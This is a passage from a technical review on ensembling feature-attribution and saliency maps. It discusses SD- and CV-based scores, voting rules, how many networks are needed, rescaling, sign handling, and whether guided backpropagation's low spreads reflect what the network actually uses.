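Z-scores cause an additional problem, because pixels of below-average importance have negative values. If two pixels both have a mean of −0.5 but SDs of 0.2 and 1, dividing the mean by SD + 1 gives scores of −0.42 and −0.25. The pixel on which the methods disagree more ranks higher, whereas with a positive mean it would rank lower. Subtracting the SD instead avoids this, because a larger SD always lowers the score.

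In the experiments, very small weights gave nearly the same scores as the plain mean, as expected. Compared with a weight of 10⁻⁷, larger weights slightly improved the deletion score but worsened the insertion score.

### What the gain from subtraction depends on

Some of the gain probably comes from limiting the influence of poor explanation methods. Suppose six methods give a pixel a Z-score of 0 and the seventh gives it 3.5, while all seven give another pixel 0.4. The means are 0.5 and 0.4, so the plain mean ranks the first pixel higher. Subtracting half an SD (calculated by dividing by T, as Mahlau and Nolde do) changes the scores to −0.11 and 0.4, which reverses the order.

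Their test of ensemble size fits this explanation. They started with the best method and added the others in order from best to worst. The insertion score of the plain mean fell when they added the fourth, fifth and seventh methods. Subtracting the SD from the mean made the drop smaller, and the advantage of subtraction over the plain mean grew with the number of methods. An ensemble of two methods gave the best deletion score, and the plain mean did better than subtraction on deletion in small ensembles.

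The networks in a deep ensemble normally have similar accuracy, so there may be no outlier to suppress. If only one network highlights a pixel, that may be because only that network uses it. The comparison is therefore good evidence about combining explanation methods, but much weaker evidence about combining retrained networks.

Subtraction is also misleading if someone reads the result as a map of attributions. With the signs of A and B flipped, their scores would be −0.82 and −1.18, so the inconsistent feature would seem to lower the output more strongly. This isn't a problem in a ranking from most positive to most negative. For a map of strength, it would be better to move each mean towards zero by half an SD, stopping at zero.

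After subtraction, the scores also no longer add up to a difference in the model's output, as the means of integrated gradients or SHAP values do. In the example, the four means sum to 1.64, but the four scores sum to only 0.82, half of the output difference, and the map no longer describes the averaged model.

### Putting the size back into the signal-to-noise ratio

*RoSHAP* proposes a score for ranking features over a whole dataset. For each bootstrap run, it adds up the absolute SHAP values of a feature over all inputs, and then combines the totals from the runs:

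score = (share of runs with a non-zero total) × median² / SD

The median covers only the non-zero totals. The score, median²/SD, is a signal-to-noise ratio (median/SD) multiplied by a size (the median). If the values in the four-feature example were such totals, A would score 20, B 1.4 and C 0.03. The score therefore separates B from C, which the CV does not.

RoSHAP is computed from absolute values, so it doesn't capture changes of sign. D would score 2.2, higher than B, even though D raises the output in some networks and lowers it in others.

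The researchers tested the score on artificial data with 600 observations and 1,000 features, only ten of which were informative about the class. They trained boosted decision trees on 1,000 bootstrap samples. Eight of the ten informative features ranked in the top 12, and the lowest ranked 85th. With only ten bootstrap samples, eight again ranked in the top 12, but the lowest fell to 317th. In a single SHAP run, five ranked in the top 12, and the most informative feature ranked 669th.

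These results show a clear benefit from using many runs, but they don't establish that the formula itself helps, because the comparison lacks the plain mean over the same 1,000 runs. Part of the contrast also depends on the choice of single-run method, since a single run of LIME placed six informative features in the top 12.

### When does combining explanation methods help?

*NormEnsembleXAI* (2024) rescales the maps of different methods and then takes their mean, minimum or maximum at each pixel. Taking the minimum lowers the rank of features that the members disagree about, and taking the maximum raises it. Across the five networks in the example, A ranges from 0.76 to 0.84 and B from 0 to 1.60, so the minimum ranks A higher and the maximum ranks B higher.

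Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, studied when a combination beats the best single method. They used ten explanation methods, two network architectures, ImageNet and three sets of medical images. They divided each image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels (256 patches for an image of 224 by 224 pixels) and looked for the 20 most important.

Besides averaging, they tried four voting rules that use only each patch's rank. In a Borda count, each method gives points to every patch according to the patch's position, and the points are added up. Reciprocal rank fusion works similarly but gives much more weight to the top positions. The Schulze method compares patches in pairs, and the Kemeny–Young method selects the ranking that differs least overall from the individual rankings.

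Voting rules of this kind have theoretical guarantees if each ranking is a noisy copy of one true ranking, and if the probability of a ranking falls exponentially with its distance from the true one:

P(ranking) ∝ exp(−γ × distance from the true ranking)

Here γ controls how quickly the probability falls. Nobody knows the true ranking, so Xu and colleagues used the combined ranking in its place. They then kept the top few explanations, choosing the smallest number for which the distances passed a statistical test of fit to the formula.

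The table shows their fidelity score for ResNet-18 with the 20 patches masked. They define fidelity as a decrease in performance but mark lower values as better, so the numbers presumably measure the remaining performance. DermaMNIST is a set of skin images.

| Combination | ImageNet, all methods | ImageNet, filtered | DermaMNIST, all methods | DermaMNIST, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.34 | – | 0.52 | – |
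| Simple average | 0.37 | – | 0.57 | – |
| Borda count | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Schulze | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Kemeny–Young | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The simple average did worse than the best single method on both datasets, while all four voting rules beat that method after filtering. But on a related measure, which tracks changes in the predicted class, the filtered votes did worse on ImageNet, scoring between 0.37 and 0.43 compared with 0.34 for the best single method (lower is again better).

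Xu and colleagues conclude that combining explanations works when they fit the assumed noise. But the filter also removes some methods, and if those are the weaker ones, their removal could account for much of the gain. Averaging the same filtered explanations would have helped separate the two effects, but they report an average only for the unfiltered ones.

Both studies suggest that averaging does not reliably improve the very top of the ranking. In Mahlau and Nolde's study, the plain mean had a higher insertion score than any of the seven methods it combined, which seems to conflict with the other study's result for the simple average. But on deletion, which also removes the most important parts of the image first, the mean was close to the best single method and did not beat it.

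The guarantees also assume that the rankings are independent, but explanations of the same network are not independent. To test how much this matters, Xu and colleagues trained models on separate parts of the data and combined their explanations. They found that the results did not differ meaningfully from those for models trained on the same data. Dependence between members may therefore be a smaller practical problem than including poor explanations.

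### Learning the weights

One can also weight each member and optimise the weights, instead of adjusting each pixel by its SD. Mahlau and Nolde describe earlier work that combined explanations to make the result less sensitive or less complex. Xu and colleagues mention weighting by quality and supervised learning among existing approaches, but did not test them.

A learned combination can do worse than the plain mean when its settings are reused on another dataset. In Mahlau and Nolde's comparison, a restricted Boltzmann machine with settings tuned on ImageNet had a slightly higher insertion score than the mean on ImageNet (0.3827 compared with 0.3808). With the same settings on traffic signs, it scored 0.6312, well below the mean's 0.6740. Mahlau and Nolde found good settings very hard to choose, and they could not reproduce the large improvement in deletion scores that earlier work had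 reported for this approach.

For an ensemble of networks, fixed weights have one advantage over any formula that uses the SD. If the explanation method is linear, the weighted mean is the explanation of an actual model, which a researcher can run and test. There is generally no such model for a map of means divided by, or reduced by, their SDs.

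## How many maps are needed, and how should they be prepared?

Five maps can be enough to rank features whose means clearly differ, but estimating each feature's standard deviation (SD) to within about 10% takes around fifty. The summaries also depend on whether researchers rescale the maps, whether they keep the signs, and which output the maps explain.

### The SD and the standard error of the mean

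Adding members to an ensemble makes the estimate of the SD more precise, but it doesn't make the SD itself smaller. It does shrink the standard error of the mean, SD/√T, which describes how far the estimated mean is likely to be from the true one.

*On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) illustrates the difference with blood sugar. Suppose 36 people have a mean of 106 mg/dL and an SD of 30. About 95% of individuals should lie between 46 and 166. The standard error is 30/√36 = 5, so the population mean probably lies between 96 and 116.

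Feature B in the four-feature example has a mean of 0.80, an SD of 0.75 and a standard error of 0.34. If the SD stayed the same with 500 networks, the standard error would fall to 0.03. A researcher would then know B's average attribution accurately, but the next network could still give B an attribution near zero or twice the average.

Habibzadeh notes that many authors report the standard error because it makes their data look less variable, and recommends 95% confidence intervals for error bars in charts. Such an interval suits a claim about the mean map, but the SD is the right choice for showing whether a retrained network would give a similar map. With twenty ensemble members, standard-error bars are about 4.5 times shorter than SD bars, so an unlabelled bar is close to useless.

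Adding members to an ensemble improves estimates only of the kind of variation it contains, so even a thousand dropout runs of one network give no information about how much the maps would vary if the network were retrained.

### Errors in the estimated SD and CV

For normally distributed values, Ahn and Fessler (2003), in *Standard Errors of Mean, Variance, and Standard Deviation Estimators*, give an approximation that makes the relative error of an estimated SD:

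relative error of SD ≈ 1/√(2(T − 1))

With five members, the standard error of the estimated SD is 35% of the SD. A 95% interval for the true SD runs from 0.60 to 2.9 times the estimate, so B's true SD could be anywhere from 0.45 to 2.2. Small ensembles also underestimate the SD on average, by 6% with five members and 3% with ten, even when the formula divides by T − 1.

The coefficient of variation (CV) has an additional source of error, because the mean in its denominator is also an estimate. Arachchige, Prendergast and Staudte (2019), in *Robust analogs to the Coefficient of Variation*, cite an approximation from Miller (1991):

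standard error of CV ≈ CV × √((0.5 + CV²)/(T − 1))

The 0.5 comes from the error in the SD, and the CV² from the error in the mean. Feature A's CV is 0.04 ± 0.014, and nearly all of that error comes from the SD. B's CV is 0.94 ± 0.55. With five networks, we can therefore tell that A is relatively more consistent than B, but not whether B's CV is closer to 0.5 or 1.5, or whether B is relatively more variable than C, whose CV is 0.79 ± 0.42.

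The approximation is rough for B because a 95% interval for B's mean includes zero, so the true CV could be extremely large. For D, the formula gives 42 ± 870, which makes the estimate practically meaningless.

The table shows how the errors fall as the ensemble grows. The last column gives studies that used ensembles of each size.

| T | Standard error of mean, as a share of the SD | Relative error of SD | Relative error of B's CV | Used by |
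|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 35% | 59% | Chen and colleagues |
| 10 | 32% | 24% | 39% | Wickstrøm and colleagues (dropout), Roddan and colleagues |
| 30 | 18% | 13% | 22% | Woerl and colleagues (main measurements) |
| 50 | 14% | 10% | 17% | Woerl and colleagues (example images) |
| 200 | 7% | 5% | 8% | Bogaert and colleagues |

Since Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro do not state T, nobody can work out the corresponding errors for their SD and CV maps.

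Real attributions may need larger ensembles than the table suggests. If a feature's attribution is near zero in most networks and occasionally very large, the SD depends heavily on how many of the rare large values the sample includes. For an exponential distribution, which has this shape, the relative error of the SD with thirty members is about 26%, twice that for normal data.

Some results seem to show that far fewer maps are enough, but they rely on measures that combine many pixels or features. Woerl and colleagues found that the overall sizes of the mean map and the SD map settled after a small number of networks. Each size is a total over thousands of pixels, so errors at individual pixels largely average out. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that its stability score changed little with the number of runs for LIME, SHAP and DiCE (a method that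 looks for small input changes that would alter the prediction), although five runs seemed to overestimate the distances between features on one dataset. This score also summarises many features, so it can be stable while the SD of any one feature is still uncertain.

### How many networks does a ranking need?

Ranking features by their means can take far fewer networks than measuring their spread. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, derive the number needed to keep the chance of putting two features in the wrong order below 5%:

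T ≥ 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

Here Δ is the gap between the two features' true means, and σ is the SD, across networks, of the difference between their attributions. For B and C, the five networks give estimates of Δ = 0.78 and σ = 0.74, so three networks would be enough. A and B have the same estimated mean, and if their true means are also equal, they can't be ranked however many networks are used.

The formula can also require training many models. In a breast-cancer dataset, the two features with the least stable order were measurements of perimeter and area. Their Δ/σ was about 0.15, for which the formula requires about 120 models. Their order still flipped 29.8% of the time with ensembles of 25, but it did not flip with ensembles of 50, far fewer than the formula requires. Caraker and colleagues mention a pool of 50 models for a related check. If they drew these ensembles from that pool without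 replacement, every ensemble of 50 contained the same models, so the order could not flip.

To save computation, they suggest starting with five models, going up to ten if a screening test flags an unstable pair, and to 25 if the result is borderline. They estimate that this would average about 12 models per dataset.

### Pixels that look reliable by luck

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 SDs to estimate, one per pixel, and a small ensemble will badly underestimate some of them. If every pixel had the same true SD and normally distributed attributions, an ensemble of five would give about 4,500 pixels an estimated SD below half the true value, and about 360 of those would be below a quarter of it. With ten members, these counts would fall to about 660 and 3. With twenty members, they would fall to about 20 and practically none.

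Neighbouring pixels often have similar attributions. This doesn't change the expected number of lucky pixels, but it makes them cluster, so they can look like a meaningful part of the image.

Selecting the pixels with the highest means and lowest SDs tends to favor pixels whose means are overestimated and whose SDs are underestimated. A second ensemble would typically give the same pixels lower means and higher SDs.

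The simplest correction for testing many pixels divides the 5% error rate by the number of pixels, which leaves about one in a million for each. With five members, a pixel would then need a t-statistic of about 50, or a CV below 0.045. Feature A would just pass. With twenty members, a pixel would need a t-statistic of about 7, or a CV below about 0.63. Such extreme thresholds depend on the attributions being normally distributed, and five values are too few to confirm that. The correction also applies only to the claim that a mean differs from zero, not to the claim that a spread is small.

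Pooling pixels into regions reduces the number of comparisons. For example, one can divide the image into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, sum each network's attributions within each patch, and compute the mean and SD of these totals across networks. Under the same assumptions, only about two patches would have an estimated SD below a quarter of the true value. Summing has to come before computing the SD, because averaging an existing SD map over a patch gives the spread of a typical pixel, not of the patch's total. Positive and negative attributions within a patch can cancel in the total. Researchers should fix the patches before they look at the summary maps.

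The most direct check is to measure the SDs again with new members. If a researcher selects pixels with one ensemble of five and measures their SDs with another, typically only two or three of the 360 pixels that had a low SD by chance would have such a low SD again. Ten networks are enough for both steps, five for each. A new ensemble does not remove biases that both ensembles share, such as those from the architecture.

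A researcher may also stop adding networks because the results look stable by chance at one of several checks. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that their step-by-step procedure would need stricter thresholds for this reason, and present it as a practical heuristic.

### Rescaling each map

Researchers often rescale each map to run from 0 to 1 before they combine the maps, by subtracting its smallest value and dividing by its range. This can remove real disagreement. Suppose three networks give these attributions to features X, Y and Z:

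| Feature | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Mean | SD | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, original | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.67 | 1.15 | 0.43 |
| Y, original | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Z, original | 0 | 0 | −2 | −0.67 | 1.15 | −1.73 |
| X, rescaled | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Y, rescaled | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Z, rescaled | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

After rescaling, the networks' maps seem to agree perfectly. This is reasonable for the first two, whose maps differ only in strength. But the third network did not use Y, and Z lowered its output. Rescaling changed Y's attribution from 0 to 0.5 and Z's from −2 to 0.

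A feature that has the highest attribution in every map has a mean of 1 and an SD of 0 after rescaling, no matter how much its original attributions varied. Rescaling can therefore produce the high mean and low spread that people take as a sign of reliability.

Rescaling each map to the range 0 to 1 can also create disagreement. If a feature has an attribution of 1 in two networks, and the minimum is 0 in both maps but the maximum is 2 in one and 10 in the other, its rescaled values are 0.5 and 0.1. A single extreme pixel can thus change the apparent spread everywhere else.

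Mahlau and Nolde compared this method with Z-scores, L1 rescaling, L2 rescaling and no rescaling. L1 rescaling divides a map by the sum of its absolute values, and L2 rescaling divides it by the square root of the sum of its squares. For each option, they computed the plain mean of the maps from their seven explanation methods on ImageNet. Rescaling from 0 to 1 gave the best insertion score, while L1 and L2 gave the best deletion scores. Z-scores came close to the best on both, so Mahlau and Nolde chose them as the best balance.

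They also point out that rescaling a map to the range 0 to 1 uses only its lowest and highest values, so methods that give many pixels high scores, such as Grad-CAM and RISE, contribute more to the mean.

This comparison is useful for averaging maps from different explanation methods, but it did not test the SD or CV. L1 and L2 suit those summaries better because they keep zero at zero, whereas the other two shift it, which changes what the CV measures. In the example, L1 would make the first two maps identical and leave the third clearly different, with attributions of 0.5, 0 and −0.5.

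Attributions computed with one method across retrained networks already share a unit, so it is usually better to leave them unscaled. Rescaling makes sense if the only question is whether the networks agree on the pattern, and L1 or L2 normalization is then safer.

### Keeping or dropping signs

*Ensemble learning with 3D convolutional neural networks for connectome-based prediction* (2018) took the absolute value of each network's gradient, kept the largest value across input channels at each location in the brain, and then averaged the maps.

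Taking absolute values changes the spread as well as the mean. Feature D's attributions become 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.2, with an SD of 0.29, and its CV falls from 42 to 0.42. D then looks more consistent than B, although D raises the output in some networks and lowers it in others. Even pure noise gets a moderate CV, since the absolute values of a normal distribution centred on zero have a CV of about 0.76.

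Sign changes occur in practice. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) trained 100 models on each of 100 splits of a dataset. Attributions flipped sign between seeds in a deep network, whereas explanations of boosted decision trees were nearly the same with every seed. A map of absolute values would hide the flips. It is safest to compute the signed summaries first and add the mean absolute value as a separate map.

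### Which output do the maps explain?

If the networks predict different classes, using each network's own prediction combines maps for different classes. Suppose five two-class networks have identical gradients, and a feature has a gradient of 1 for "happy" and −1 for "surprised". Three networks predict "happy" and two predict "surprised". With "happy" as the fixed class, the feature has a mean of 1 and an SD of 0. With each network's own class, the attributions are 1, 1, 1, −1 and −1, which gives a mean of 0.2 and, entirely because the predictions differ, an SD of 1.10 and a CV of 5.5.

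Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro compared maps for the predicted class with maps for the true class on a surprised face from FER+, where their networks often made mistakes. The maps differed slightly with integrated gradients and even less with guided backpropagation. The researchers suggest that averaging hid the effect, or that most of the predictions were correct.

The two kinds of map are identical for every member that predicts the true class. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the choice of class is harmless, unless we know how many members predicted a different class. A better test would use images on which the members are evenly split.

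In use, the true class is normally unknown, so the natural fixed choice is the class that the whole ensemble predicts. The maps can explain either the logit or the probability of that class. Woerl and colleagues chose logits because confident networks have tiny probability gradients, as in the earlier two-class example. If all the networks are very confident, the SDs of their probability gradients will also be tiny, even if the networks rely on different pixels.

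### What a paper should state

To interpret a set of summary maps, a reader needs to know:

- what varies between the members, what stays fixed, and how many members there are
- the formulas for the SD and CV, including the divisor (T or T − 1) and any constant in the denominator
- what the authors did to each map before summarising, in order, including rescaling, clipping, absolute values and the merging of colour channels
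- which class the maps explain, whether it is the same for every member, and whether the output is a logit or a probability
- whether error bars show an SD, a standard error or a confidence interval
- how the authors chose the pixels, regions and example images they discuss, and whether they checked them on a fresh set of members

Publishing the individual maps would help even more, because readers could recompute the summaries with other choices of scale and sign. Ten maps of 224 by 224 pixels take up only about 2 megabytes.

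## Does agreement across the ensemble show that a feature drives the output?

Agreement shows that an attribution does not depend on whatever differs between the members. The attribution could still be wrong, because all the members may share the same error.

Let c(t,i) be what feature i really contributes to the output of network t, for instance the change in the output when someone removes the feature. Each attribution is then that contribution plus two errors:

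E(t,i) = c(t,i) + b_i + e(t,i)

The error b_i is the same in every member, while e(t,i) varies between members. The shared error adds its full amount to the mean but does not affect the SD. Feature A in the four-feature example has a mean of 0.80 and an SD of 0.032. If its shared error were 0.80, A would contribute nothing on average, and its SD would still be 0.032.

The members of a deep ensemble have the same training data, architecture and explanation method, and any of these could produce a shared error. An edge detector used as the explanation method is an extreme case, because it marks sharp transitions in an image without using the network. It would produce identical maps for five different networks, with a high mean along every outline and an SD of zero.

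A low spread is evidence about the networks only if the explanation method's output depends on what the networks compute. Even then, the networks may all rely on a cue that a person would consider a bad reason for the output.

### Why guided backpropagation gives low spreads

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro recommend guided backpropagation because its maps vary little between ensemble members. But other researchers had already found that its maps also change little when they should change a lot.

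In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, for example, Adebayo and colleagues randomised networks from the top layer down. Once the top layer is random, the class scores are meaningless. The maps from input gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation stayed the same in every network and dataset they tried. The guided backpropagation maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector.

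Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, give a reason. They analyse a network with random weights, in which each filter in the first layer looks at small patches of the image. The filters that respond to a patch are those that resemble it at least slightly, so their average looks like the patch. Guided backpropagation adds up the responding filters, multiplying each by its weight v in the next layer if v is positive and by zero otherwise. With many filters, the result for one patch is approximately proportional to:

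average of max(v, 0) × average of the responding filters

The average of max(v, 0) is about 0.4 times the SD of v, so each patch reappears in the map, and together the patches reconstruct the image. For the plain gradient, this factor is instead the average of v, which is zero, so the filters cancel and leave only noise.

Two untrained networks with unrelated weights will therefore give nearly the same guided-backpropagation map, and the match gets closer as the networks get wider. Although neither network has learned anything, their mean map would show a recognisable object and their SD map would be almost dark.

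Training makes the reconstruction less complete. Trained early layers respond mainly to edges and certain patterns, so plain background disappears from the map. The later layers still have very little effect on the map. In VGG-16, an image classifier, Nie and colleagues found that the map looked almost the same whether the last few layers were trained or random, whereas randomising the first layer blurred it. They also altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, while the guided-backpropagation map hardly changed.

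Networks in a deep ensemble probably learn similar edge filters in their early layers, because most image classifiers do. If they differ mainly in their later layers, guided backpropagation will miss most of the differences between them. Suppose 90% of a pixel's score comes from the image and 10% from how each network uses the pixel. The image part is 0.8 in every network, and the network part has a mean of 0 and an SD of 0.5. The pixel then has a mean of 0.72, an SD of 0.05 and a CV of 0.07. These values are nearly as good as feature A's, although the networks do not use the pixel in a consistent way.

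This may also explain why Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro saw little difference between guided-backpropagation maps for the predicted class and for the true class. A method that barely distinguishes between classes would give that result no matter how many of the networks were wrong.

### Several explanation methods can share an error

Agreement between explanation methods can mislead in the same way. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested eight methods that alter the backward pass, including guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation. They found that seven of them, all except DeepLIFT, produce maps that do not depend on the weights of the later layers.

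Some of these methods pass back only positive scores. Each layer then multiplies the scores by a matrix without negative entries, and a long chain of such matrices turns almost any starting scores into the same pattern. Suppose there are two positions, and each layer keeps two-thirds of a score in place and moves one-third to the other. One class starts with scores of (1, 0) and another with (0, 1). After one layer they have (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67), and after five layers (0.502, 0.498) and (0.498, 0.502). One version of layer-wise relevance propagation produced practically identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" from the same photograph.

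Guided backpropagation loses the information in a different way, with a similar outcome. Agreement among five of these seven methods would provide little more evidence than the result of one.

### The case for guided backpropagation

The best defence comes from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They replaced regions of an image with blurred copies, in order of attribution, and measured the effect on the network's output. Guided backpropagation identified the important regions substantially better than input gradients or integrated gradients, although it does worse than both in tests that randomise the network's weights.

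They give two reasons to distrust the randomisation test. First, SSIM, the usual measure of similarity between two maps, depends on their covariance, which is close to zero if the maps are noise. A noisy method therefore gets a very low similarity and passes easily, even if its maps are useless. Second, randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can use it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after the upper layers are randomised.

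The argument about the lake is sound, but it covers only the dark parts of a map, and the usual reading of a high mean and a low spread is about the bright parts. The lower layers may respond strongly to an edge that the trained upper layers ignore, and the argument does not justify a high score for that edge.

Guided backpropagation has done better in later work than in the 2018 papers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) cites a causal reformulation of the test, motivated by the finding that the original results depend on the data distribution. Guided backpropagation passes the reformulated test.

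*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) extends Nie and colleagues' theory to three related methods. It argues that such a map is best read as the part of the input that the network uses, not as a score for each pixel. The map survives random weights because they still let the image through. But when Zheng and colleagues set most of the weights in the upper layers to zero, the maps lost much of their content, so guided backpropagation does not ignore those layers completely. Their theory also accounts for the good results of Binder and colleagues, since it holds that bright pixels activate many neurons, so removing them disrupts the network whatever the class.

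Zheng and colleagues also fed guided-backpropagation maps back into a CIFAR-10 classifier as if they were images. For some images, the network made the same decision from the map alone, and it had classified these images correctly more often than the others. The maps evidently contain something relevant to the network's behaviour.

I think a bright area in these maps is more likely than average to matter to the network, but a low spread there mostly shows that the networks' early layers pass on the same parts of the image. It is weak evidence that the networks use those parts for the class in question.

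In Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro's results, the method with the lower spreads was not consistently the more faithful one. Judged by the gap between the insertion and deletion scores for the mean maps, guided backpropagation did better than integrated gradients on CIFAR-10 with all four sources of ensemble members. On FER+, integrated gradients did better with all four, though by very little in two cases.

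### Sanity checks for the spread

*Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, by the same two researchers, proposes that randomising a network's weights or its training labels should raise the SD. The researchers randomise the layers nearest the input first, the opposite order from Adebayo and colleagues. Guided backpropagation's maps depend mainly on the early layers, so passing the test in this order does not answer the objection that the maps ignore the later ones.

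The CIFAR-10 experiments used a small convolutional network, with dropout as the only source of members. The California Housing experiments used a small dense network and all four sources. A dash marks an untested combination.

| Data and source of members | Guided backpropagation: weights | Guided backpropagation: labels | Integrated gradients: weights | Integrated gradients: labels | LIME: weights | LIME: labels |
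|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, dropout | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | – | – |
| Housing, dropout | Pass | Fail | – | – | Fail | Pass |
| Housing, DropConnect | Fail | Fail | – | – | Fail | Fail |
| Housing, Flipout | Fail | Fail | – | – | Fail | Pass |
| Housing, deep ensemble | Pass | Pass | – | – | Pass | Pass |

Only seven of the sixteen tests on the housing data were passes, four of them by the deep ensemble. The paper's conclusion that dropout and ensembles always pass is too strong, because dropout failed two of its four housing tests and the researchers did not try ensembles on images or with integrated gradients.

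The four passes on CIFAR-10 are also doubtful, because there the researchers measured the SSIM between the original SD map and the new one and counted a fall as a pass, rather than checking whether the SD rose. A fall shows that the map changed, but not whether the SD went up, went down or moved to other pixels.

With integrated gradients, the SD seems to have gone down, as in the earlier nearly blank mean and SD maps. A network with random early layers may give nearly the same output for the image and the baseline, which leaves very little to attribute. An SD that shrinks towards zero is a failure by the researchers' own expectation, but the blank map counted as a pass because it no longer resembled the original.

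The label test has a different problem. After training on shuffled labels, the SD map for integrated gradients still had an SSIM of 0.894 with the original, where 1 means identical. For guided backpropagation, the figure was 0.510. The integrated-gradients SD map had therefore hardly changed, although the second network had learned nothing that would help it classify new images. One likely reason is the multiplier in the method:

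SD_i = |x_i − x′_i| × SD of the average gradient along the path

With a black baseline, bright pixels get a large SD and dark pixels a small one, whatever the labels were.

After training on shuffled labels, the example maps for guided backpropagation were noisier and the SD was visibly higher. This is better evidence that the method really passes the randomisation test, but Binder and colleagues showed that noise alone also lowers SSIM. A clearer test on images would measure the overall size of the SD map, alone and relative to the mean map, before and after randomising.

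### Why dropout and deep ensembles give different spreads

Deep ensembles may have an advantage in these tests that has little to do with the quality of their spreads. If each member receives its own random weights, the members' maps are bound to disagree. So are the maps of networks that each memorise shuffled labels in their own way. With dropout, all the runs share one set of random weights, so the spread depends on the strength of that network's connections, and random connections can easily be weaker than trained ones.

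The two approaches can also disagree about a feature in a normally trained network. For example, if two housing columns are always equal, half of all training runs might produce networks that rely only on the first column, and the other half networks that rely only on the second. In a large deep ensemble, each column would then have an attribution of 1 in half of the networks and 0 in the rest, so both columns would have a mean of 0.5, an SD of 0.5 and a CV of 1.

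Suppose we apply dropout to one of the networks that rely on the first column. This network has ten hidden units of equal strength, and dropout switches off each with a probability of 0.5 and doubles the signal of those that remain. Across the dropout maps, the first column has a mean of 1 and an SD of 0.32, and the second has a mean and SD of zero. The dropout maps don't show that another training run could have reversed the roles of the columns.

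Dropout can also give a larger SD than retraining does. If every training run connects a feature to the output through a single hidden unit of strength 1, the SD across a deep ensemble is zero. With dropout, the attribution is either 0 or 2, with a mean of 1 and an SD of 1. So a dropout SD is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the SD from retraining.

Agreement also depends on which layers vary. Where possible, *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* applies the uncertainty methods to only the last layer of its housing networks. Dropout there cannot reveal any uncertainty about the earlier layers. On a deep image network, dropout in the last few layers could leave guided-backpropagation maps almost unchanged, and the resulting low SD would look very reassuring.

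### A misleading cue that every network learns

Even a perfectly faithful explanation method will show a low spread for a misleading cue if every network has learned that cue from the training data. Suppose most of the training photographs of malignant moles include a ruler, and few of those of harmless moles do. Every network in the ensemble may learn to use the ruler. The ruler's pixels will then have a high mean and a low SD, and removing the ruler will lower every network's score for "malignant".

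In this case, the usual reading is literally correct, because the ruler does drive the output. But a doctor who concludes that the highlighted area is a medical reason for the diagnosis is mistaken. Training more networks on the same photographs will not expose the problem, and neither will bootstrap samples, since rulers are associated with malignant moles in almost every resample. Exposing it requires photographs that break this association, such as ones of harmless moles next to rulers.

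Misleading cues may even have lower spreads than good evidence. In the experiment with "John" and "James", the maps of different models agreed almost perfectly because one word decided the class, while maps for real texts agreed less. A ruler is a similarly simple cue, but the features that distinguish the moles are more varied, so different networks could easily rely on different ones.

Guided backpropagation is a risky way to find such cues. A ruler has sharp edges, so it could score highly even in networks whose output doesn't depend on it.

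### Is the spread larger when the prediction is wrong?

If a low spread were a sign of a trustworthy explanation, one might hope to see higher spreads for wrong predictions. Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *VOICE*, found something of this kind, but within a single network. Their method works as follows:

1. Compute an ordinary saliency map for the predicted class.
2. For each other class with a probability above 0.00001, compute a map of what favours the predicted class over that one.
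3. Take the variance of these contrast maps at each pixel, which gives an uncertainty map.
4. Measure how much the uncertainty map overlaps with the ordinary map, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A large overlap means the contrast maps differ at the pixels that the ordinary map highlights. The researchers used 500 ImageNet images, six networks and four explanation methods. The table shows the average overlap for two of these methods.

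| Network | Grad-CAM, correct | Grad-CAM, wrong | Guided backpropagation, correct | Guided backpropagation, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.533 | 0.624 | 0.047 | 0.076 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.716 | 0.788 | 0.159 | 0.217 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.723 | 0.830 | 0.032 | 0.045 |
| VGG-16 | 0.394 | 0.523 | 0.033 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.589 | 0.786 | 0.031 | 0.052 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.715 | 0.752 | 0.061 | 0.052 |

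The overlap was higher for wrong predictions in 22 of the 24 combinations of four methods and six networks. Both exceptions were on the Swin Transformer, the most accurate network. One of them, with Grad-CAM++, depended on the brightness threshold for counting a pixel as highlighted. At a threshold of 0.1, the overlap was 14% lower for wrong predictions, but at 0.7 it was 73% higher.

The pattern is fairly consistent, but the overlap may largely repeat information already in the class probabilities. A network is often unsure when it makes a mistake, so more classes pass the probability cutoff and more contrast maps enter the variance. Prabhushankar and AlRegib report that the overlap tends to behave like the log-likelihood, a standard measure based on the class probabilities. They did not test whether it detects errors among predictions made with equal confidence.

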